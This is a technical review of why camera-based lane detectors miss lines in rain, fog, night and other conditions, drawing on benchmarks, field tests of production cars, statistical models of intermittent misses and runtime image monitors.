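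Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish the causes. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions for which a European car was designed. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images. A third sign may be in the training data but remain unlearned because the developers chose settings that gave the best overall score. Hodge and colleagues call this third sign out-of-distribution with respect to the model, but under the definition based on the training process, it is in-distribution and badly learned.

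A miss in rain need not involve a shift, but it can, even when the rain is familiar. In the frequency example, every additional miss happens in ordinary, familiar rain, but there are more misses because the weather shifted.

### Is "inside the distribution" well defined for images?

Guérin and colleagues object that nobody can say where the training distribution ends. When they brightened the test images of a ten-class photo collection, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Any of these steps could serve as the boundary, with no clear reason to prefer one. Lohn likewise found that accuracy declines gradually as images become less like the training data.

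Geometry seems to offer a sharper boundary for what counts as "inside the distribution". An image can be treated as a point with one coordinate for each pixel value, so the phrase might mean inside the convex hull of the training images. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board.

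Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) show why this fails in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside their convex hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. By this formula, CULane's 133,235 images would be enough for only about 45 dimensions, while CLRNet's input has 768,000 (800 by 320 pixels, with three colour values each). Real images are not spread evenly, but tests on real image collections led to the same result. Practically every new image is outside the hull, including those that networks handle well.

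Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be measured in a network's internal activity rather than in pixels. In small networks trained on handwritten digits or small photographs, the last layer before the output had 128 neurons, but four to eight numbers were enough to describe its activity without loss of accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images fell inside the hull of the training images. Even so, accuracy was more closely related to a test image's distance from the nearest training examples than to whether it fell inside the hull. Both sides of this dispute therefore give reasons not to use the hull to predict whether a network will be right.

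If images count as outside the training conditions when their probability density is low, the result depends on how the images are represented. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that this is true even if the density is known perfectly. Probability density is probability per unit of some scale, so it changes with the scale. Suppose the fog density β in the training images is spread evenly between 0.005 and 0.03 per metre, so that no value in this range is rarer than any other. Visibility is about 3/β, so the same images have visibilities from 600 down to 100 metres, but their probability density per metre of visibility is 36 times higher at 100 metres than at 600. A rule that flags low probability density would pick out the thinnest fog on the visibility scale and nothing in particular on the β scale.

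The probability of a stated range doesn't have this problem. Visibility between 100 and 150 metres corresponds to β between 0.02 and 0.03, and 40% of the training images fall in that range on either scale. The definition at the start of this section therefore refers to the probability of a kind of image. Someone still has to choose the ranges, and Le Lan and Dinh conclude that such assumptions should be explicit.

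The definition can be exact when the process that generates the images is fully known. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million images of 3D objects, drawing the camera and light settings at random from fixed ranges. The test images came from the same ranges, so there was no shift, yet a standard network, ResNet, identified only 75% of the objects correctly. Starting from correctly classified images, a search that moved the camera within the permitted ranges found an error in 71% of cases, with an average change in camera position of 1.83%. The study counters the claim that "inside the distribution" can have no exact meaning for images, and it supports the second premise of the rain argument. But its images showed single rendered objects, and nobody knows the process behind a set of real road images that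 completely.

For real roads, a practical way to define the boundary is by measurable conditions. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers set bounds on quantities such as rain and wind when they specify a system, and use those bounds to decide what is in or out of distribution. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) uses similar scales to draw a different boundary, based on a detector's performance. It keeps the road scenes fixed, varies weather and light together, and maps the combinations in which the detector reaches a required F1 score.

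With both boundaries on one map, conditions that were in training but where the model misses the required score are familiar and hard. Conditions beyond the training range where it still reaches that score are unfamiliar and easy. The map is reliable only if its scales cover the conditions that affect the image. If it records rainfall and daylight but not drops on the windscreen, a frame can lie well inside the training range and still look unlike anything in the training set.

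## How detectors score in conditions they were and were not trained on

A low score in bad conditions is easier to interpret when the training and test images come from the same collection, because the detector was then probably trained on similar conditions.

### CULane: training and test images from one city

Pan and colleagues mounted cameras on six cars with different drivers and recorded more than 55 hours of video on city streets, rural roads and highways in Beijing. They extracted 88,880 frames for training, 9,675 for validation (choosing settings such as the confidence threshold) and 34,680 for testing. Annotators marked up to four lines per frame as smooth curves and ignored lanes beyond a barrier.

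The image folders are labeled with driver numbers, and the three test folders have different numbers from the three used for training and validation. Near-identical frames from one drive therefore shouldn't appear in both groups. But the camera may sit at a slightly different height or angle in another car, so even in this matched test, the images may differ a little from the training images.

Pan and colleagues sorted CULane's test images into a normal category and eight difficult ones, which make up 72.3% of the images. The training images have no such labels. They probably include night and glare, since the same project recorded both the training and test images, but only a count could confirm this. There is no category for rain or fog. Zhao and colleagues describe the vast majority of images in CULane and two similar collections as sunny daytime scenes, so a good CULane score is almost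 no evidence of how well a detector works in heavy rain.

GFSR has the highest CULane score of three detectors published in 2026, with an F1 of 81.46. Borhani, Mordan and colleagues (2026), in *PoseDriver*, reached 80.01 with a keypoint detector, and the best result in *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* is 79.09. The lead over older work is tiny, since Borhani and colleagues list CLRerNet, from 2023, at 81.43. Wang and colleagues give these scores by category for GFSR and two predecessors:

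| Test images | SCNN (2017) | CLRNet (2022) | GFSR (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.60 | 93.73 | 94.27 |
| Shadow | 66.90 | 82.51 | 83.53 |
| Night | 66.10 | 75.37 | 76.55 |
| Dazzling light | 58.50 | 75.30 | 75.99 |
| No visible line | 43.40 | 54.58 | 55.39 |
| Whole test set | 71.60 | 80.47 | 81.46 |

Between 2017 and 2022 the score rose by about 16 points in shadow, 17 in dazzling light and 9 at night, although CULane's training images stayed the same. Many of SCNN's errors in these conditions therefore came from learning the conditions poorly, rather than from missing training images or missing evidence in the picture.

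No category's score in the table has risen by more than 1.2 points since 2022. The remaining errors may be almost impossible to reduce, but GFSR is built on CLRNet and could also share its weaknesses.

The 18-point gap between normal and night images overstates the effect of darkness. CULane's normal category excludes crowded streets, curves, shadows and other difficulties, while a night image may contain several of them. GFSR scores only 5 points lower at night than on the whole test set.

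Small score differences within a category also mean little. When Wang and colleagues tried GFSR with six backbones, its scores in dazzling light ranged from 72.03 to 75.99, and a 101-layer backbone scored lower than a 50-layer one.

The lowest scores come from roads with no visible line, where the annotators inferred the position from the surroundings. Another annotator might have drawn the same line more than 10 pixels to the side, which is enough to prevent a match, so part of the shortfall may come from the labels. Some of SCNN's errors across the whole test set were also near misses. When Pan and colleagues lowered the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.3, which tolerates a shift of about 16 pixels, SCNN's F1 rose from 71.6 to 80.9.

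Detectors also see less variety in training than the number of frames suggests. Before training GFSR, Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicate frames, which left 55,698 of the 88,880.

### OpenLane: bad weather in the training images

OpenLane, a collection of about 200,000 road images, includes the bad weather that CULane mostly lacks. Borhani and colleagues compared detectors trained on the full training set, with a required overlap of 0.3:

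| Detector | All images | Extreme weather | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT, small version | 28.3 | 32.0 | 27.6 |
| PersFormer | 42.0 | 43.7 | 36.1 |
| CondLSTR, large version | 63.4 | 55.1 | 57.3 |
| PoseDriver, largest version | 71.5 | 63.9 | 69.2 |

The best detector scored 7.6 points lower in extreme weather than overall, even though its training included such weather. This fits the earlier argument that a condition can still be hard for a detector trained on it.

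The two weakest detectors in the table, however, did better in extreme weather than overall. A plausible explanation is that the extreme-weather images show simpler roads. Weak detectors struggle mainly with complicated layouts, so simpler roads help them even in the rain. Strong detectors can handle most layouts, so faint lines account for more of their remaining difficulty. The largest version of PoseDriver also scored lower at intersections (61.2) than in extreme weather.

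### OpenLane: conditions left out of training

Wu and colleagues used OpenLane's labels to create deliberate shifts, as part of a study on estimating a detector's score without labelled test images. They trained CLRNet three times, each time on images from a single weather condition, time of day or type of scene, and then tested it on the others:

| Training images | F1 in the same condition | F1 in conditions left out |
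|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.61 | Foggy 0.63, cloudy 0.55, overcast 0.54, rainy 0.47 |
| Daytime | 0.63 | Night 0.61, dawn or dusk 0.56 |
| Residential areas | 0.60 | Highway 0.60, suburbs 0.57, urban 0.41, parking lot 0.37 |

The detector trained only on clear-weather images scored slightly better in fog than in clear weather. Fog can't make lane markings easier to see, so the foggy images must have been easier in some other way, or the fog was thin.

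Chance may also have affected the score in fog. OpenLane consists of segments of about 200 consecutive frames, each recorded on one drive. If the foggy subset contains only a few segments, one easy road could raise its score noticeably.

CLRNet scored 14 points lower on rainy images, but rain itself may not explain the whole drop. The model also scored 6 points lower on cloudy images and 7 points lower on overcast ones, even though clouds don't hide lane markings and an overcast sky removes the hard shadows that can resemble them. It may have come to rely on the look of sunlit roads, or the roads in these subsets may have been harder. Both explanations could also apply to the rainy images, and might account for up to half of the drop there.

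Differences in scenery can be large enough to produce such results. The detector trained in residential areas lost 19 points on urban streets and 23 in parking lots, more than the other two detectors lost in any weather or at any hour. If a detector scores 0.60 on highways and 0.41 in cities regardless of the weather, and cities appear in 20% of the clear images and 60% of the rainy ones, it will average about 0.56 in clear weather and 0.49 in rain. Scenery probably had a smaller effect on the clear-weather detector, because its training images were not all from residential areas.

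The daytime detector scored only 2 points lower at night. On the Austrian test track, contrast was highest on dry roads at night, so many night images may be easy even though they are unfamiliar. The detector scored 7 points lower at dawn and dusk, perhaps because a low sun shines into the camera, though the scenery could differ here too.

A weather label is a poor measure of how hard an image is. It groups drizzle with downpours and thin fog with thick fog, and it leaves out the layout of the road. Comparing rainy and clear images within one type of scene would partly control for road layout.

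### LanEvil++: the same simulated road with and without an illusion

A simulator can change the light or the road surface without changing anything else. Zhang and colleagues used one to build LanEvil++, a benchmark with 94 driving scenes. It contains an unaltered scene and one to ten altered versions for each of 14 types of illusion, so differences in scenery matter much less than in OpenLane.

Zhang and colleagues trained seven detectors, including SCNN and CLRNet, on 40,000 simulated images without added illusions and tested them on 50,292 others. Accuracy in this benchmark is the share of labelled points that the detector places within 20 pixels of their labelled positions. For F1, a line counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct.

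On average, the illusions reduced accuracy by 5.27 points and F1 by 10.49. F1 fell further because of the 85% rule. If the share of correct points on a line drops from 88% to 82%, accuracy loses only 6 points, but a correct line becomes both a missed line and a false one. The table gives the average loss for each group of illusions:

| Illusion | Loss of accuracy (points) | Loss of F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
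| Shadows | 7.20 | 12.80 |
| Reflections | 6.95 | 13.39 |
| Traffic covering the lines | 2.96 | 7.20 |
| Road damage and similar marks | 2.59 | 3.92 |

Shadows lowered the detectors' average accuracy more than any other illusion, and Zhang and colleagues call them the most disruptive. But five of the seven detectors lost more to reflections than to shadows, in both accuracy and F1. Shadows rank first on average mainly because of BezierLaneNet, a curve-fitting detector that lost 9.54 points of accuracy to shadows and 5.87 to reflections. For the other six, reflections were about as harmful as shadows or somewhat worse.

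Severity mattered more than the type of illusion. The average loss rose from 2.51 points of accuracy and 6.94 points of F1 at the mildest of five levels to 19.07 and 33.89 points at the most severe.

These figures also show that the overall average gives more weight to mild illusions. Even if the middle three levels reduced accuracy only as much as the mildest, weighting all five levels equally would give an average loss of (4 × 2.51 + 19.07) / 5, or 5.8 points, which is more than the reported 5.27. The same detectors would have had a larger average loss on a test set with a higher proportion of severe images.

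Zhang and colleagues also tested pairs of illusions, with 100 images for each pair. GANet, a keypoint detector, lost an average of 8.9 points of accuracy with paired illusions, compared with 7.5 with single ones. However, it lost 9.2 points with shadow and reflection together, less than with either alone in the main test (9.58 and 10.02, respectively). The two tests evidently used different scenes, because GANet's accuracy without illusions was much lower in the paired test. This small experiment therefore doesn't establish how illusions interact.

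All of these losses involve a shift between training and test images, since the training images contained none of the added illusions. But unfamiliarity may not be the only cause. When a car covers a line, even a detector trained on such scenes would have to guess the line's position from the surroundings. The shadow of a fence often leaves the real line visible, so training could help more in that case. Zhang and colleagues recovered some accuracy with a special training method.

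The losses on real roads may be larger or smaller. When Zhang and colleagues trained LaneATT on their simulated images and tested it on CULane, its F1 was 69.32, compared with 76.68 for a version trained on CULane. Training on simulated instead of real images therefore lowered F1 by about 7 points, even without any added illusion.

### Six networks on snowy and dark roads

Ortegon-Sarmiento, Kelouwani and colleagues (2022) report the largest losses in *Analyzing Performance Effects of Neural Networks Applied to Lane Recognition*. They replaced the final layers of six image-classification networks, such as AlexNet and ResNet-50, so that each network output seven points on each of the two lines that bound the car's own lane.

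The training set was small: 2,450 images from TuSimple, a collection from American roads in good or moderate weather. For the difficult conditions, the researchers used a different camera, mounted on the bonnet of a car belonging to a university in Quebec, and tested 100 images per condition. Accuracy is the share of points close enough to their labelled positions. The averages over the six networks are:

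| Test condition | Source of the images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | TuSimple | 88.7% |
| Day, light snow | Quebec | 64.8% |
| Day, moderate snow | Quebec | 62.6% |
| Night, no snow | Quebec | 48.6% |
| Shaded or partly covered road | Quebec | 32.8% |
| Night, snow | Quebec | 14.0% |

Ortegon-Sarmiento and colleagues report that the networks' accuracy was 75.2 percentage points lower on snowy roads at night than on clear days, which is a relative drop of about 84%. On the snowy roads, the networks often followed false lines formed by snow and ice.

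The conditions were outside the training distribution, so this is a distribution shift. But the camera, its position and the country changed along with the weather, and there were no clear daytime images from the Quebec camera for comparison. Every drop in score in the table may therefore be partly due to the new camera and roads. Wu and colleagues originally planned a similar comparison between datasets, but found that different labelling styles made it unreliable.

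Accuracy on the images taken in light snow by day, which came from the same camera, was 24 points lower than on TuSimple. If light snow did not make the lines easier to find, and the roads were similar, the change of camera and country lowered accuracy by at most about 24 points. Accuracy at night without snow was 40 points lower than on TuSimple, so at least 16 of those points were probably due to darkness.

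Comparing the Quebec images with each other avoids the change of camera. Accuracy was 62.6% in moderate snow by day and 14.0% on snowy roads at night. This is better evidence that the combination of snow and darkness was very hard for these networks, but it doesn't show how they would have done after training on snowy nights.

Accuracy in good conditions also did not reliably predict accuracy in bad ones. NASNet was the most accurate of the six on clear days, at 92.07%, and the least accurate at night without snow, at 40.39%. AlexNet was the least accurate on clear days but came second at night, with 51.43%.

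### What a clean test would need

Wu and colleagues' result for rain doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the lack of rain in training, because they didn't train a second CLRNet on both rainy and clear images and test it on the same rainy frames. If that model also scored 0.47, the lack of rain in training would explain none of the loss, and if it scored 0.61, it could explain all of it.

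Zhao and colleagues came closest to such a test with their generated weather. They prepared two collections of 24,000 images each for training and validation. One contained only clear CULane images, and the other contained 4,000 clear images and 4,000 each of generated snow, rain, fog, night and dusk. They trained CLRNet on each collection and tested both versions on the same generated images. They also collected 200 real images per difficult condition and used them to compare the weather-trained version with one trained on an equal number of original CULane images.

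| Test images | F1 without generated weather in training | F1 with generated weather in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 87.28 | 91.64 |
| Generated rain | 71.48 | 85.30 |
| Generated fog | 58.31 | 85.38 |
| Real rain | 74.78 | 77.58 |
| Real fog | 50.00 | 65.57 |

The version trained only on clear images scored 29 points lower in generated fog than on clear images. For the version trained with weather images, the gap was 6 points, so unfamiliarity seems to explain most of the loss in generated fog. Training on more clear images made little difference in fog. A third version, trained on only 4,000 clear images, scored 58.54, about the same as the version trained on six times as many.

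Training on generated weather raised F1 by 13.8 points in generated rain but by only 2.8 points in real rain, a gain that could be chance with 200 images. Real rain may be hard even for a detector trained on it, or the generated rain may not have resembled real rain closely enough to help much. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because neither version of the detector had trained on real rain.

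The generated images kept the lines easy to see. They also added five conditions at once, so the improvement in fog may come partly from training on snow or dusk images, or from the detector learning the generator's style.

The weather-trained version's higher score on clear images should also be treated with caution, because it was trained on far fewer of them. More varied training data can raise the score, but so can overlap between the training and test scenes, such as a foggy copy of a clear test image among the training images.

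A cleaner test would add one weather condition at a time to the training set, using real images with recorded fog density or rainfall. All frames from a given road would go in either the training set or the test set, not both. The training sets with and without the added condition would have the same size and mix of roads. Training the detector several times on each set would show how much the scores vary by chance.

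The difference in error between the two versions would then measure how much error comes from not having trained on rain. The version trained on rain could still make errors because the images contain too little evidence of the lines or because it had too few rainy examples to learn from. Repeating the training with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rainy frames from different drives would help to distinguish these causes. If the error kept falling, more examples were still helping. If it levelled off, more rainy images of the same kind would be unlikely to help that detector, although a better network might still find lines that it missed.

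## Why the same conditions produce a miss one moment and not the next

A trained lane detector is a fixed calculation, so it normally returns the same lines and scores for the same image. In steady rain, though, it may find a line, lose it and find it again within seconds. These failures look random because the weather seems not to have changed.

### Four cars in the same spray

The same thing can happen over whole drives. In *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), the American motoring organisation AAA describes a test on a closed course in California. It drove four 2020 models with lane keeping switched on: a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan. The cars travelled at 45 mph (72 km/h) along a lane about 580 metres long, and the drivers kept only a light touch on the wheel.

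Each car made four ordinary runs, then four in simulated rain. A nozzle sprayed one litre of water a minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran at a middle speed. The road stayed dry, and AAA avoided low sun.

In AAA's tests, cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of the 16 runs with spray, or 69%. The Tiguan left the lane in all four of its runs with spray. The RAV4 left it in the first and third but not in the second and fourth, although AAA had changed nothing in between. The RAV4 also left the lane in one of its four runs without spray.

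Four runs per car is a small sample. The RAV4 failed two of its four, which fits any true failure rate from about 7% to 93%, so its results don't show that spray made it worse. AAA's summary doesn't give the share of crossings for the runs without spray. A car can also cross a marking because it steers badly, even if its detector has found the line. The Tiguan's four failures are more convincing, as is the fact that the Enclave swung from side to side more widely and more often with spray than without.

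AAA also stamped a fixed pattern of dirt and insect remains on the glass in front of the cameras, but this made little difference to lane keeping. Moving water may therefore be worse for a detector than a fixed obstruction, though the water and dirt covered the glass differently.

### Repeating the conditions does not repeat the images

AAA could repeat the flow of water but not the position of each drop, so the detector received a new series of images on every run. The images also change from moment to moment within a single drive. At 45 mph and 30 frames a second, a car moves 67 centimetres between frames. In that time new drops land, the wiper blade moves, the camera may change its exposure, and every pixel receives a slightly different number of photons. Many of the network's input values therefore change, even though the wet road may look the same to a person in both frames.

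Detectors that carry information forward from earlier frames can give different results for the same image, depending on those frames. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their video detector, SIGMA-Lane, by corrupting its stored information along the edges of obstacles. The detector's missing rate rose from 0.162 to 0.182, and from 0.236 to 0.367 in a version without the gates that protect the stored information.

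### How a small change becomes a miss

Most small changes in an image have no visible effect because a clear line scores far above the confidence threshold. They matter when a line's score is close to the threshold.

Suppose a line's score varies from frame to frame around a mean μ, with a standard deviation σ, and follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the threshold is t, the distance from the mean to the threshold, measured in noise widths, is

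m = (μ − t) / σ

The probability of a miss is the part of the bell curve below the threshold, Φ(−m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| m | Chance of a miss per frame | Missed frames per hour at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | about 150 |
| 2 | 2.3% | about 2,500 |
| 1 | 16% | about 17,000 |
| 0 | 50% | 54,000 |

This example uses a threshold of 0.39, which Honda and Uchida chose for CULane, and an invented noise width of 0.05. On a dry road the line has a mean score of 0.54, so m is 3 and the detector misses it about once every 25 seconds. Rain lowers the mean score to 0.44, so m is 1 and the detector misses the line almost five times a second. The mean score falls by less than a fifth, but misses become over 100 times as frequent. The detector still finds the line in 84% of frames, so someone looking at single frames would see it succeed in some and fail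 in others, although the rain appears the same.

Rain can have this effect without lowering the mean score. If moving drops raise the noise width from 0.05 to 0.15 while the mean stays at 0.54, m also falls from 3 to 1.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why combined problems are so much worse than single ones. If worn paint lowers m from 3 to 2, the miss rate rises to 2.3%. If rain then lowers m to 1, the miss rate rises to 16%. Recordings from production cars fit this pattern. *OpenLKA* (2025) is a dataset of 389 hours of driving with lane keeping in 62 car models. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) attributes most of the failures in a related collection to faded markings, low contrast between the markings and the road, and sharp curves. It also found that faded markings caused much more trouble in bad weather or poor light.

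An earlier paper on the dataset, also called *OpenLKA* (2025), describes a sudden downpour in Florida during which lane detection became very weak and the car drifted more than a metre to the right. A drift that large takes more than one bad frame, so how misses are spread over time also matters.

### How long an outage lasts

If frames were independent, long outages would be rare. Let p be the chance of a miss in one frame. An outage of at least five frames starts with a frame in which the detector finds the line, followed by five misses. The expected number per hour is therefore

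108,000 × (1 − p) × p⁵

At m = 1, p is 0.159 and the result is about nine. An outage of ten frames or more (a third of a second) would occur only about once in 1,100 hours.

A miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely, because a drop that covers the line usually still covers it in the next frame, and worn paint stays worn for many metres. Zhang and colleagues report that CLRNet, tested on the video benchmark OpenLane-V, missed a line in both frames of 22.4% of neighbouring pairs and in only one frame of 5.4%. Its overall miss rate was therefore about 25% (22.4 + 5.4/2). If misses were independent between frames, a detector with that miss rate would miss the line in both frames of only 6% of pairs and in one frame of 38%.

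CLRNet's rates also imply that about 89% of missed frames were followed by another missed frame. If the same held in the rain example with m = 1, outages of five frames or more would occur roughly 1,200 times per hour instead of nine, with the same total number of missed frames.

The 89% probably makes the typical outage look longer than it is, because the benchmark includes lines that are hard to find throughout a clip. It also combines all kinds of weather, so the length of outages in rain has to be measured separately. F1 can improve while the output becomes less steady. When *WASABI* (2026), a program that stabilises lane maps from frame to frame, was tested without its tracking, F1 rose from 0.412 to 0.422, but the flicker rate of the labels on lane boundaries also rose, from 0.0271 to 0.0278. The full program waits until it has matched a new lane several times before reporting it, which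 lowers F1.

Clustered misses can also explain the RAV4's results. Each of AAA's runs lasted about 29 seconds. If outages long enough to send the car out of its lane occurred at random, once every 42 seconds on average, half of the runs would contain at least one.

### The same training, run twice

Chance also affects the network during training, before the car is built. Training starts from random weights, uses the images in random order and often flips or shifts them at random. A number called the seed determines all these choices, so a different seed produces a different network.

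Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on the same small photographs, changing only the random seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. But the seed could change whether a network classified a particular photograph correctly. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one photograph correctly.

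A network's mistake on one photograph was also almost useless for predicting its other mistakes. For example, 36.2% of the networks were right about the first photograph, 60.7% were right about a second, and 21.8% were right about both, almost exactly the 22.0% expected if the two results were independent (0.362 × 0.607). The lucky and unlucky results largely cancelled out over the test set, so the average hardly changed.

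The average is similarly stable for lane detectors. Honda and Uchida trained one version of CLRNet with five seeds and obtained F1 scores between 80.20 and 80.34. These scores don't measure how many lines one network found and another missed. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) compares networks by their outputs before the threshold is applied, because these can differ even when accuracy is similar.

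Two detectors with the same design, training images and F1 score can fail on different stretches of road because they were trained with different random seeds. That doesn't explain why one car stops detecting a lane line and then detects it again, since the car's weights stay fixed until the next software update.

Seeds seem to matter more under a distribution shift. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied after removing the chance effects of a limited test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. If lane detectors behave the same way, networks trained without rain will differ more from one another in rain than on dry roads. Jordan did not find out why the variation grows.

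### What the word "rain" leaves out

Some failures look random only because the observer has recorded too little. Suppose that m = 3 in half of the frames labelled "rain" and m = 0 in the other half, where a drop covers part of the line. An observer who records only the label would find misses in 25% of the rainy frames, with no apparent pattern. Someone who also recorded the drops would find misses in 0.13% of the frames without a drop over the line and 50% of the frames with one.

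Field tests often use labels this broad. *Road Infrastructure Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems* (Reddy, 2019) reports tests of a Volkswagen e-Golf and a Toyota Auris on about 600 kilometres of provincial roads in the Netherlands. The cars were slightly more likely to detect both lines in "rainy" conditions than in "dark" ones. Reddy attributes this to the rain, almost all of which was light.

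Another Dutch study, *Infrastructure Assessment for Operational Design Domain of Lane-Keeping System* (Chaudhary, 2021), compared two production cars from different manufacturers, called X and Y. Both drove a route of at least 200 kilometres, mostly on provincial roads, over two days in January. A camera filmed each dashboard, and a program read from the display whether the car had detected the lane.

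Car X detected the lane 99.9% of the time, whatever the weather or light. Car Y did so on only 57% of 2,154 short stretches of road, and its results varied with both:

- **Weather:** Car Y detected the lane less often on wet roads than on dry ones. It did better in rain than on dry roads, but rain made up only 3.5% of the data.
- **Light:** Detection differed significantly between day, dusk and night. However, Chaudhary's results chapter reports better detection by day, while the summary reports better detection at night.

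When Chaudhary analysed all the factors together, weather no longer had a significant effect. But the estimated effect of a wet road was −21, with a standard error of about 5,460, so the analysis could not measure that effect and doesn't show that weather was harmless.

Lane width had a large effect on detection. Car Y missed some very bright, well-kept markings, mostly in lanes less than 3 metres wide or in lanes with a solid line on the left and a dashed one on the right. Chaudhary then excluded both kinds of lane and looked only at night driving. On the remaining 17.2 kilometres, car Y detected the lane 99.4% of the time, with a single miss.

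Chaudhary suspects that the manufacturer programmed car Y to withhold lane keeping in narrow lanes. If so, a fixed rule caused many of the apparent misses, and the camera may have detected those lines. The 57% is therefore a poor estimate of how often car Y's detector failed, but the comparison shows that two cars can respond very differently to the same roads.

### Errors that more training can and cannot remove

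Some misses would be unavoidable even with a complete description of the conditions, because some images do not contain enough information to locate the lane line. This irreducible error can be defined exactly.

For the simple question of whether a line runs through a certain part of the image, let r be the probability that it does, given everything in the image. The best possible detector answers "yes" if r is above 0.5 and "no" if it is below. Its chance of being wrong is

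min(r, 1 − r)

The irreducible error is the average of this value over all images. Suppose 100 foggy images contain the same evidence, and the road has a line at that spot in 70 of them. The best possible detector reports a line in all 100 and is wrong in 30.

Uncertainty that comes from the image in this way is called aleatoric. Uncertainty is epistemic when the image contains enough evidence but the network was trained on too few examples to learn how to use it. More rainy training images reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty because they add no information to the image the detector has to interpret.

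Jordan's classifier shows how large the epistemic part can be. Removing 80% of the training images lowered its average accuracy from 94.4% to 87.5%. At least 6.9 of the resulting 12.5 percentage points of error were therefore epistemic, because restoring the images would remove them. Combining the answers of many networks trained on the smaller set recovered only 2.3 points.

Some detectors estimate aleatoric uncertainty. *FastDraw* (2019) predicts a probability distribution for a line's position rather than a single position. The distribution was wider where the position was poorly defined, for example where a marking was broad or a car hid it. These examples came from a dataset with only sunny or overcast weather. The network learns its estimates from training images, so they may be wrong in conditions it has learned poorly.

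If a detector finds a line in one frame and misses it in a nearly identical one, both frames may well contain enough evidence to detect it. Such misses may therefore be reducible, even though they look random. Better training could raise the mean score and move m from 1 to 3, which would remove almost all of them without any change to the images.

The tests of production cars can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because neither AAA nor Chaudhary reports what the detectors were trained on. The Tiguan's detector may have been trained on too few images with water on the windscreen, or the spray may have hidden the lane markings from the camera. Chaudhary suggests that car X did so well because its manufacturer trains the network on images from customers' cars, but doesn't report how many of those images showed rain.

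Whether an error is irreducible also depends on the equipment. A camera with a wider brightness range might still record a line when glare saturates another camera's image, and any remaining error would then depend on training. Similarly, a wiper blade may hide a line completely in one frame but not in the frame before. The error is irreducible for a detector that receives only the later frame, but one that uses both might avoid it.

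How much earlier frames help depends on how similar their noise is. If a detector averages a line's score over k frames, and the noise in any two of them has a correlation ρ, then m becomes

m / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With m = 1 and four independent frames (ρ = 0), the result is 2, and the chance of a miss falls from 16% to 2.3%. If the same water drop covers the line in all four frames, so that ρ is 0.8, the result is 1.08 and the chance of a miss is still 14%.

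## Predicting misdetections from the image alone

If a program could predict when a lane detector will miss a line, the car could warn the driver or briefly rely on earlier frames. The simplest candidate is an input monitor, which assesses the camera image without using the lines the detector reports. Some monitors measure image quality, and others measure how much the image differs from the training images.

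### Measuring image quality

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple image-quality monitor for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate four numbers for each training image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges.
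2. Fit a smooth curve to the distribution of each number.
3. Set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example the outer 1%.
4. Calculate the same four numbers for each new image, and reject the image if any of them is outside its limits.

If the limits exclude the lowest and highest 1% of each curve and the four measured properties vary independently, the monitor rejects 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, of images that resemble the training set. With more properties, the monitor would catch more kinds of degradation but also reject more good images.

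Separate limits on each image measure can't catch odd combinations, such as the brightness of noon with the colours of night. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) therefore combined twelve measures, including contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels. They used American driving images to train a normalizing flow, a network that learns how probable each combination of values is. In a small test on five images, its score responded to added darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and sensor distortion. With features from an image-classification network instead of the twelve measures, they could not reliably detect any of the six. Such features describe what is in the picture and contain little information about how clear it is.

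### Measuring distance from the training images

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the training images. Comparing pixels directly works poorly, because moving the camera slightly changes most of them. Most detectors therefore compare features, the numbers that a network calculates from an image. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of features, μ is their average over the training images, and S describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have averages of 100 and 50 and standard deviations of 20 and 5. An image with the values 140 and 35 is 2 standard deviations from the first average and 3 from the second, so D is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6.

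Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, used a more flexible version with LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the lanes from seven cameras:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep the features from the lower half of each camera's view, which contains most of the road.
2. Compress each camera's features to 128 numbers.
3. Describe the training images as a mixture of 32 or 64 bell-shaped clusters.
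4. Calculate the probability density of a new image under this mixture. The lower the density, the higher the novelty score.
5. Flag the image if its score exceeds a threshold chosen on held-out training data.

The score depends on the choice of features, as Le Lan and Dinh's proof about probability density implies. Because the score is computed from the network's own features, this kind of monitor has to run part of the network first.

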